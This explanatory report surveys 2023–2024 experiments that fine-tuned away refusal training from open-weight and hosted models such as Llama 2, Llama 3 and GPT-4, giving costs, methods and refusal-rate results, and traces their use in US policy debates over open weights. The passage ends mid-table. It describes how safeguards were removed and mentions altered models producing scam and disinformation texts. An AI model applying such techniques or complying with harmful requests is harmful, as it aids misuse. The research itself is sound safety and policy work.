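# Safety-Removal Studies as Evidence in the Policy Debate over Open-Weight AI Models

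## Open model weights and the question in dispute

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama models are the best-known early examples, and later ones include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. From 2023 on, researchers showed that anyone who holds the weights can undo this training quickly and at little cost, leaving a model that no longer refuses but keeps its other abilities. This procedure is called safety removal. The experiments became evidence in a policy debate, first in the United States and then in Europe, over whether governments should restrict the release of weights. One side concludes that safeguards on openly released models are inherently fragile, while the other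 mostly accepts the experimental result and asks how much harm the released models add.

### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model takes in text and uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to calculate what text should come next. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. Training software sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to bring the model's output closer to the examples it receives. A finished model is a large file plus a modest amount of code to run it, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

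In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 million graphics-processor hours across four sizes of the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) calculated in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices of early 2024. Pretraining gives a model its grammar, its facts and whatever skill it has at programming or reasoning. It also exposes the model to the ugly and dangerous material in the text. Meta removed some sites with a lot of personal information from Llama 2's training data but did no further filtering, partly so that the model could be used for tasks such as recognising hate speech. It warned users to deploy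 the pretrained model only after significant safety tuning.

The next stage is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behaviour. Meta's annotators first supplied 27,540 example answers for the model to imitate. They then compared more than a million pairs of answers and picked the better one in each. Meta used these choices to train a separate scoring model, then adjusted the language model towards answers that scored well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. For this part, Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and chose the safest of the replies.

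Touvron and colleagues print examples that show the change. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the model wrote one that included an invented robbery. After safety training, the model declined and offered advice on honest communication. On ToxiGen, a standard test for hateful text, the share of toxic output from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6% after pretraining to 0.01% after all fine-tuning.

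Training of this kind changes which answers a model gives. Removing the underlying knowledge is a separate research aim, called unlearning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, finds that robust versions have proved hard to achieve. One of Meta's experiments suggests that refusal can be only loosely tied to a model's other abilities. The company trained six variants of the model on amounts of safety data ranging from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples, and held the roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour constant. Safety scores rose sharply with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. The scores came from Meta's own scoring models. The experiment only added refusals, so it does not prove that somebody else can remove them as neatly, though it makes that result less surprising.

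Researchers usually track safety training by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines to answer. Successful safety removal sharply lowers this rate. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and who judged the answers, and Touvron and colleagues give the same caution about their own safety ratings, which are based on about 2,000 hostile prompts. The refusal rate also does not measure the quality of the answers, so a model that responds to a request for dangerous instructions with nonsense still counts as having complied.

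Models also refuse some harmless requests. Meta found that its model wrongly declined about 0.05% of ordinary requests and a much larger share of 210 harmless requests written to look alarming, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Some people therefore have innocent reasons to want a model without refusals. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and cannot do so with a model that suppresses such speech.

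### Hosted and downloadable models

Users can reach a hosted model only through a service run by its developer or another provider. The weights stay on the company's machines, and the user sends in text and gets text back. Some companies offer only an app, others let programmers connect their own software, and a few let customers fine-tune the model through the service without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Most such releases are still not open source in the usual sense, because the developers keep back the training data and training code, and some, including Meta, attach licences that limit use.

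The operator of a hosted model can put further protections around it. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists content filters and control over access points, which lets the operator enforce its usage rules. Users still get around these protections by sharing prompts that make hosted models answer requests they would otherwise refuse ("jailbreaks"), and researchers have used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to strip protections from GPT-4. But the operator can screen the data customers send for fine-tuning, mix safety examples into it, and cut off abusive customers. According to NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter, such measures do not work reliably once the weights are widely available.

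The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, examined the question in 2024 because a 2023 executive order had required a report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covers large general models that pose serious security risks or that someone could easily modify to pose them. The *Background* chapter of NTIA's report lists three consequences of releasing weights.

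Users can customise an open-weight model in ways its developer did not plan. They can fine-tune it on new data, such as text in a language neglected in the original training, and they can shrink it, trim it or merge it with other models. Customisation takes far less money and knowledge than training a model from scratch, and it is much of the reason open weights appeal to researchers and small companies. The same access lets a hostile user fine-tune the safeguards away and pass the altered model on to people who could not have done the work themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

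A developer that releases a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw access, moderate use, or see what people do with the model. The extent of this loss depends on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a user's own computer, a general cloud service, and a platform that specialises in hosting models. Specialised platforms know which models they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

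Finally, the model can run on private hardware. This lets a hospital or bank avoid sending confidential records to another company, but it also lets criminals use the model without anyone reading their requests. For now, size is a barrier only for the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

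### Why release cannot be reversed

A developer can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take down a model's weights, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already made. In early 2023 Meta tried to limit who could obtain its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI gave up central control from the start by releasing its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts takedowns as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a motivated person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

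The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the developer cannot make anyone adopt the update, and that malicious users have good reason to keep the old version.

Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. A restriction on release therefore has to come before the weights are released, when the least evidence exists, since most research on what these models can do uses models already in circulation. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after the model was public.

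### What an argument for restriction has to establish

Removable safeguards do not by themselves make a case for restricting release. An argument that starts from them needs four claims:

1. People can remove a released model's safeguards cheaply.
2. The model keeps its abilities after the removal.
3. Those abilities enable serious harm.
4. That harm exceeds what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and the open-weight models already released.

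The cost of removing a model's safety training matters relative to the cost of training a comparable model. If the two were equal, a malicious group would gain little from the release of the weights. But pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 368,640 processor hours, or roughly $660,000 at the price Kapoor and colleagues used, while NTIA cites a figure of under $200 for removing the safety training from the chat version with its performance intact. Preserving performance matters as much as the low cost, because a model that agreed to everything but had lost its competence would be of little use to anyone. Researchers therefore test a model's general abilities before and after the change.

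Safety-removal studies measure the resources needed to remove a model's safeguards and the abilities that remain afterward. Few participants in the debate now dispute that safeguards can be removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove. Kapoor and colleagues, who doubt much of the evidence of added harm, concede that users can fine-tune the safeguards away. The fragility argument is that nobody can rely on safeguards in released weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo them. On its own, this argument supports a testing rule that a developer should judge a model by what it can do once a hostile user has altered it. Seger and colleagues recommend risk assessments of that kind, and the UK AI Security Institute regards them as a crucial step before open release.

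Justifying a ban or a licence also requires evidence about the world outside the model, and here the disagreement begins. A refusal rate near zero means that a model will attempt a dangerous request, but not that its answer brings the person asking any closer to a weapon. NTIA noted that making a pathogen or a toxin takes expertise and laboratory equipment as well as information. Uplift studies test the effect directly by measuring how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. Seger and colleagues granted that the models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but argued for restricting the more capable models they expected soon.

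Marginal risk is the harm that open weights add beyond hosted models, existing technology and models already released. A model that far outperforms a search engine may add almost no risk beyond an open-weight model that people downloaded the month before. Readers who agree about the removal experiments can therefore call the same release dangerous or harmless, depending on which comparison they make. NTIA cited the $200 result and still concluded, in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, that the government should not restrict the availability of weights.

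The finding that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models has changed little since 2023, but how much harm removal could do can change with each generation of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. It also reports that, since January 2025, several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If an open-weight model became equally capable, anyone with a copy could remove such safeguards.

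## The experiments that removed safety training, 2023–2024

The policy debate drew mainly on six experiments published between October 2023 and July 2024. In each, the researchers took a model whose developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests, altered it, and compared its answers before and after. Four experiments used only open-weight models, one used only a hosted model, and one used both.

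### The six studies

In October 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Shadow Alignment* on eight chat models from five organisations, including two sizes of Llama 2. The researchers worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built one of the eight models. They asked each model 200 sensitive questions before and after further training that took no more than an hour on one graphics processor. The questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which the team had deliberately left out of the training. The original models answered between none and about a quarter of the questions, and the altered models answered nearly all. The effect carried over to other languages, although the team had used only English in the training. An altered Llama 2 model answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in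 French, up from about 19% in each.

The same month, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compared the smallest Llama 2 chat model with a hosted one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford and IBM Research, assembled 330 harmful requests covering eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after a fine-tuning job that cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. The share still reached 87.3% when the team used training examples that contained no toxic wording and that none of the tested moderation tools flagged.

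Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on widely used, harmless data, as a company might when building its own product. The share of worst-graded answers rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19% for Llama 2, and from about 5% to between 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a school that customises a model as a tutor and relies on its original safeguards, unaware that they have weakened. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (January 2024), a brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, described both the hostile and the harmless experiments to policymakers.

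Two more papers appeared at the end of October 2023, from overlapping teams around Palisade Research, a US non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA, a common, inexpensive form of fine-tuning, to alter all three sizes of Llama 2's chat model, concentrating on the largest. They wrote RefusalBench, a test with 783 harmful requests in seven categories such as cybercrime and harassment. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of them and the altered model refused 5. A human annotator read every answer from the altered model to check the automatic count.

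Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, also removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and examined the answers more closely. Three contractors, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged whether it was a refusal. A single rater then scored how helpful it was. The altered model scored between "moderately" and "very" helpful, higher than the top-ranked "uncensored" version of the same model, which other developers had already published on Hugging Face.

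Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to alter GPT-4, the most capable model of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had the model's weights. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Meta also used. The researchers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, were working with OpenAI to look for weaknesses. Of 59 test requests that broke the company's terms of service, GPT-4 answered 4 before fine-tuning and 56 after. The researchers also wrote 16 harder requests, and the altered model answered 10 at once and 6 after further prompting.

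The last study, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, July 2024), tested a newer generation of models. Using the newest techniques and a single processor, Volkov removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 in one minute for the version with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for the version with 70 billion. Methods that were already standard in industry took 5 and 45 minutes and cost under $0.50 and under $2.50. The output is a small file that anyone can add to their own copy of the model without repeating the work.

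| Study | Institutions | Models | Cost or time | Change in answers to harmful requests | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | UC Santa Barbara, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Eight open-weight models with 7 or 13 billion parameters | Up to 1 hour on one processor | Answered: 0–25.5% before, 98–99.5% after | Average over six tests fell by 1 point at most |
| Qi and colleagues | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford, IBM Research | Llama 2-Chat 7B; GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Worst grade: Llama 0.3% before, 50–80% after; GPT-3.5 1.8% before, 87–92% after | Main results cover safety only |
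| Lermen and colleagues | Palisade Research | Llama 2-Chat 70B, and smaller models | Under $200, one processor | Refused: 95% before, 0.6% after | Up 1 point on each of two tests |
| Gade and colleagues | Palisade Research, Conjecture, IIIT Lucknow | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | Refused: 99% before, 2% after | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Zhan and colleagues | Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Stanford | GPT-4 (hosted) | Under $245 (estimate) | Harmful answers: 6.8% before, 94.9% after | Down by up to 3 points on four of five tests, up on the fifth |
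| Volkov | Palisade Research | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 1 minute and 30 minutes | Far fewer refusals, on a par with the strongest published attacks | Minimal loss |

Hostile fine-tuning barely changed general performance wherever researchers reported it, so removing the refusals had not broken the model.

### What the costs include

The prices and times in the table cover different things. Lermen and colleagues' $200 covered both producing the training material and renting a processor. Gade and colleagues' $200 was for computing, at $1.50 an hour. Volkov's times cover only the processor, because the training material was left over from the earlier Palisade projects. Most of Zhan and colleagues' $245 is an estimate for writing and sorting examples. The remaining $63 or so is extrapolated from the price of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning for GPT-4 directly. None of the totals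 includes the cost of the researchers' expertise.

A fuller accounting would raise the cost figures but would not change the argument much. Even if removal cost ten times what Gade and colleagues paid, it would still cost less than half a percent as much as the computing for pretraining the same model. Costs did fall from 2023 to 2024, although a change in what the figures cover exaggerates the drop. Volkov attributes the drop to better algorithms and says the earlier 13-billion-parameter job took tens of hours.

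The reported costs do not show that safety removal is cheaper on open-weight models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite five of the six studies and conclude that safety removal is "far cheaper" when weights are public. But the lowest cost reported in 2023 was $0.20, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, starts from the weakness that open-weight and hosted models share and argues that restricting the distribution of weights would not address it.

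Gomes is right about the vulnerability but gives too little weight to what the operator can do afterwards. Both university teams told OpenAI what they had found. After Zhan and colleagues' report, the company began to filter some harmful inputs, which made the attack harder. This first fix was incomplete, and the team's training examples still passed OpenAI's checks when the researchers tried again. But OpenAI could keep working on the problem, while Meta could not fix the copies of Llama 2 already in circulation.

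### Who ran the experiments

University researchers led three of the six studies, those by Yang, Qi, Zhan and their respective colleagues. The other three came from Palisade Research and its collaborators and include the two most quoted figures, "under $200" for Llama 2 and "in minutes" for Llama 3. The $200 figure that NTIA cited for the 13-billion-parameter model matches Gade and colleagues' result.

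Palisade's teams were small and partly made up of trainees. The first version of Lermen and colleagues' paper listed all three authors at Palisade, but a later version lists Lermen as unaffiliated. Gade was listed at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and IIIT Lucknow, an Indian university. Both 2023 projects grew out of a summer programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research, and Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish was a mentor there. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, supplied computing. Volkov's study began as a four-week project for a course run by the education organisation BlueDot. Lermen and Rogers-Smith later presented the 70-billion-parameter result in a workshop talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

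These researchers had also taken a side in the debate over open weights. In *unRLHF*, an early account of the work, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) described their demonstration as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". A post accompanying the paper on the largest model, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, encouraged Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models. For safety reasons, the 2023 teams withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact methods, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments precisely.

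That would be a serious weakness if the finding rested on Palisade alone, but Yang and colleagues, who favour open release, reached the same result with no more than an hour of processor time. They recommend filtered training data and sturdier safeguards, and say their aim is to protect open models from misuse. Setting aside all three Palisade studies would remove the $200 and 30-minute figures but leave good evidence that removal is quick and cheap. The split between universities and non-profits is also less clear than it looks, since Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for part of Zhan and colleagues' research.

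### Why safety training proved shallow

Safety training changes a model's answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Touvron and colleagues report that in the last step of Meta's safety training, for example, the company had the model write answers under an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give similar answers without the instruction. Gade and colleagues cite successful jailbreaks as evidence that dangerous knowledge remains after such training.

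Fine-tuning works the same way whoever does it, and ordinary fine-tuning has no term in its loss function to preserve the refusals the developer trained in earlier. Training on examples of compliance therefore moves the weights towards compliance.

Meta used about 100,000 safety examples, but hostile fine-tuners needed only a tiny fraction of that number to remove the safety training. The most likely explanation is that the model already had the knowledge from pretraining and had learned to follow instructions from Meta's helpfulness training, so fine-tuning only had to change its tendency to refuse. Qi and colleagues similarly concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

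Yang and colleagues' results fit this account. Training on other subjects also undid the model's refusals about malware, which would be unexpected if it had learned to refuse one subject at a time. Similarly, Lermen and colleagues' altered model accepted most requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which their training had not covered. Volkov also used research that traces refusal largely to a single pattern in a model's internal activity.

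Refusal probably doesn't depend entirely on a single mechanism, though. Gade and colleagues' altered model still refused about one in ten requests for hate speech, while complying with almost all other requests. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 still refused some requests unlike those in its new training data until Zhan and colleagues pressed it further. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety more on some subjects than others, which suggests that developers had protected some subjects better, although Qi and colleagues think the mix of text in pretraining could be responsible instead.

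The loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data needs a separate explanation, because that data did not reward bad behaviour. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may make it less cautious. Their experiments did not separate the two explanations. Nearly all of this reasoning is based on how the models behaved, so "shallow" is best read as a description of how easily the safety training was undone.

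### What the refusal rate leaves out

The percentages in the table are not closely comparable across rows because the teams counted different things. Gade and colleagues used an existing test, AdvBench, and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers and reported the average grade and the share of answers that received the worst grade. Zhan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful even if it included some discouragement. Yang and colleagues checked answers by hand, partly because some models began by refusing and then answered anyway. Volkov found eleven ways of measuring success in the research literature.

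The results also depend on which requests are tested. Gade and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests were small variations on how to build a bomb and that the test hardly covered biological weapons, so they wrote RefusalBench. Other lists include requests that merely break a company's rules. The four requests that GPT-4 answered before Zhan and colleagues altered it were for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. A single percentage can therefore combine requests for tax advice with requests about weapons.

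Because even a nonsensical answer counts as compliance in a refusal rate, three teams also assessed the quality of the answers. Gade and colleagues used usefulness ratings. Yang and colleagues' two annotators judged 76% of one altered Llama 2 model's answers extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful. One member of Zhan's team judged whether each answer gave useful information. All of these assessments relied on people reading the text, and none of the reported scores depended on whether code ran or instructions would have worked.

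In samples that the Palisade teams published, one altered model wrote a newspaper article claiming that smoking has no real health risks, citing studies it appears to have made up. Another wrote a letter from a fictitious banker offering a share of a dead client's fortune. Meta had trained the models not to write such texts, but a person with bad intentions could have written either one without help.

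The tests of general performance consist largely of exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense puzzles. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered about 62% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Steady scores show that the altered model is about as competent as the original, but not whether it is competent enough to help with an attack.

The six studies compared their models with other models, not with a search engine or a person working unaided, so none was an uplift study. Lermen and colleagues found that a simple jailbreak, without fine-tuning, cut the Llama 2 chat models' refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to between 35% and 55%. Fine-tuning removed the rest. Such comparisons are useful for measuring how much compliance an attacker gains.

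The researchers acknowledge that they also lack evidence of actual harm. Gade and colleagues thought Llama 2 could probably already cause harm at scale, but said the severity and scope were unknown. In the later version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues describe the risk of misuse from existing models as limited, and base their advice to developers on the capabilities they expect future models to have. The policy conclusions therefore depend on a forecast that the experiments did not test. The experiments could also understate the risk, because none of the Palisade teams trained a model specifically to deceive or harass people. Gade and colleagues expected such training to make a model considerably better at both.

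Altered models also circulated before and during this research. Gade and colleagues list unrestricted versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna that other developers had released. Volkov adds that most open-weight models had no safety training to remove, and that a high-quality version of the larger Llama 3 without refusals appeared publicly 20 days after Meta's release.

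## How the finding reached the Senate and the White House in 2023

Four months before the first of the six studies appeared, senators began questioning Meta about open-weight models, which most people in Washington called "open source". The model that first worried them had no safety training to remove. The idea that safeguards would not last once a model was released came up later, in a remark at a hearing in July 2023 and a demonstration described at a closed meeting in September. On 30 October, less than four weeks after the first study appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that named the removal of safeguards as a risk.

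### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023. It let approved researchers download the weights, whereas OpenAI and Google did not release the weights of their comparable models. Within days, someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. The leak happened in March, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, and the weights also appeared on the message board 4chan, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

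On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were their parties' senior members on the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In their letter (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023), they acknowledged that open models let outside researchers find flaws and help keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they also cited Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that people had used to make fake pornographic pictures of real people, mostly women. They argued that a company could update a hosted model when abuse appeared, but a released model would always remain available to criminals.

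The senators' main example was a request for a note from someone pretending to be a son who needed money to get out of trouble. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note, so their complaint was that Meta had left safeguards out. In one of their nine questions, they asked what the company had done during and after training to prevent abuse, but they did not raise the possibility that someone could undo such training. Two of their other questions would have been relevant even in that case. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through a hosted service, and whether it had a policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

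Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open source. He said that officials dislike open models because they are harder to control, and that some makers of proprietary software would like the competition to disappear. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta's work on a version that businesses could use. Meta released Llama 2 in July, and its chat versions refused to write the kind of scam message the senators had complained about.

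### The July hearing

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 25 July, a week after Llama 2 came out. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), open release came up when Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election. Amodei suggested a law requiring labels on AI-generated material. Bengio agreed, but warned that some model weights were already available worldwide and that not everyone using them would obey it.

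Bengio also told the senators that training a large model might cost $100 million, but anyone who downloads one can tune it very cheaply for another purpose, such as acting as an internet troll. He said he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed that companies stop releasing large pretrained models. He said governments could bring this about because very few companies could make them.

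Bengio was describing how someone could give a model a harmful new task, which is slightly different from removing its refusals. But both depend on altering a model costing much less than training one. He cited no experiment, and his remedy went further than this cost difference alone can justify. He did not say how much more a troll could do with a tuned model than with the hosted models already sold.

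Amodei's testimony was relevant to that question, although he was speaking about AI models in general. Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside experts. He said that certain steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools at the time could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that AI systems might supply all of it within two to three years. He wanted outside experts to test new models before public release. This would matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. The senators had good reason to want independent evidence, however, because Anthropic competes with free models and Amodei's warning was a forecast.

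### Harris and Zuckerberg at the closed forum

On 13 September, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer brought more than 20 technology executives, researchers and advocates to the Capitol for the first of his "AI Insight Forums". More than two-thirds of the Senate attended. Each speaker had three minutes (Jalonick and O'Brien 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Organisers kept the press out of most of the meeting, and senators could not ask questions during the morning session. Hawley called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*).

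Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for criticizing social media, told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work. He said the altered model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. This account comes from a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted.

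Two people familiar with the meeting told the Post anonymously how Zuckerberg replied, and Meta declined to comment. The following week, the Center for Humane Technology published a podcast episode in which Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin recalled criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. The confrontation is therefore well attested, but the demonstration behind it is much harder to assess. The Post did not report which size of Llama 2 the team altered, how many requests they tried, or whether anyone qualified had checked the instructions. The last omission is the most serious, because weapon instructions could be fluent but unreliable, like the smoking article in Palisade's samples. The price is easier to believe, since published studies soon reported lower ones.

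Harris and Zuckerberg had stated the two main positions in the later policy debate. Harris made the fragility argument that nobody could rely on Meta's refusal training for Llama 2, because his team had undone it for the price of a laptop. He said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world" what was safe. Zuckerberg replied with a marginal-risk argument. As reported, he argued that the result gave nobody more than an internet search would, but did not deny that Harris's team had removed the safeguards.

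Both men could have been right. Only an uplift study could have settled whether the model was dangerous, and neither offered one. If, as Amodei had testified in July, certain steps in making a weapon are not on the internet, then Zuckerberg's answer was too sweeping. But if the AI tools of 2023 could supply those steps only unreliably, as Amodei had also said, Harris's demonstration was less alarming than it sounded. Zuckerberg's reply was also awkward for Meta, because if the information was harmless on the grounds that it was already public, training the model to withhold it had not protected anyone.

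The executives were more cautious about future models. In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg defended open release but said that Meta would reconsider it if AI systems came close to superintelligence. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that some open-source releases were fine but some future ones might not be. He wanted developers to evaluate models as they appeared.

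### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In the text published by GovInfo, the federal government's document service, a dual-use foundation model has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, the kind of learning from raw text used in pretraining.
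- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

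Models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block their dangerous abilities. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent would therefore still count even if its developer had trained it to refuse. The definition covers hosted models as well as open-weight ones.

The words about easy modification relate more directly to open weights. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained them in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of annotations CNAS published three days after the signing. He wrote that people can modify a finished model for a few hundred dollars and can easily train away its safeguards, "hence the inclusion of this clause". He was interpreting the order from outside government. The separate sentence on safeguards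 already covers models that have dangerous abilities but refuse to use them, so the clause on modification probably matters mainly for models that lack a dangerous ability but could gain one through cheap further training. Bengio had described something close to this in July.

The order's definition does not settle the dispute between Harris and Zuckerberg. Whether a model makes it "substantially" easier for a non-expert to build a weapon depends on how easy it was without the model, and the order does not specify that baseline. So Zuckerberg could have accepted the definition and still denied that Llama 2 met it.

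The order put few demands on the models then in circulation. It required developers of dual-use models to report their training plans, safety-test results and protections for the weights. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Scharre estimated from leaked information that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and reported that officials had chosen the threshold to cover only future systems. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the largest Llama 2 would have taken roughly 8 × 10²³, under 1% of the general threshold. Scharre also noted that companies did not need the government's approval before deploying a model, whatever their tests had found.

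The order dealt with open weights separately, in section 4.6. It describes "substantial benefits to innovation" when the weights of a dual-use model are widely available, but also "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model", the only security risk the passage names. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days, by late July 2024. The consultation had to cover the risks from people fine-tuning such models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures. NTIA, whose head is the assistant secretary named in the order, was responsible for the work.

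Section 4.6 imposed no restrictions, which Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, thought was reasonable. He wrote that undoing the safeguards of downloadable models had so far been "relatively trivial", but that their developers had not seriously considered at what point the harms of release would exceed the benefits. He hoped the consultation would show which disagreements mattered enough to need government action. Scharre already favoured export controls to stop companies publishing the weights of the most advanced models, partly because Chinese laboratories could download them and so get around American limits on chip sales.

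### What the research could have influenced

The published research came too late to have had much influence on the order, as the dates show.

| Date in 2023 | Event in Washington | Research on safety removal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Bengio tells senators that released models are cheap to tune | |
| 13 September | Harris describes a stripped Llama 2 | |
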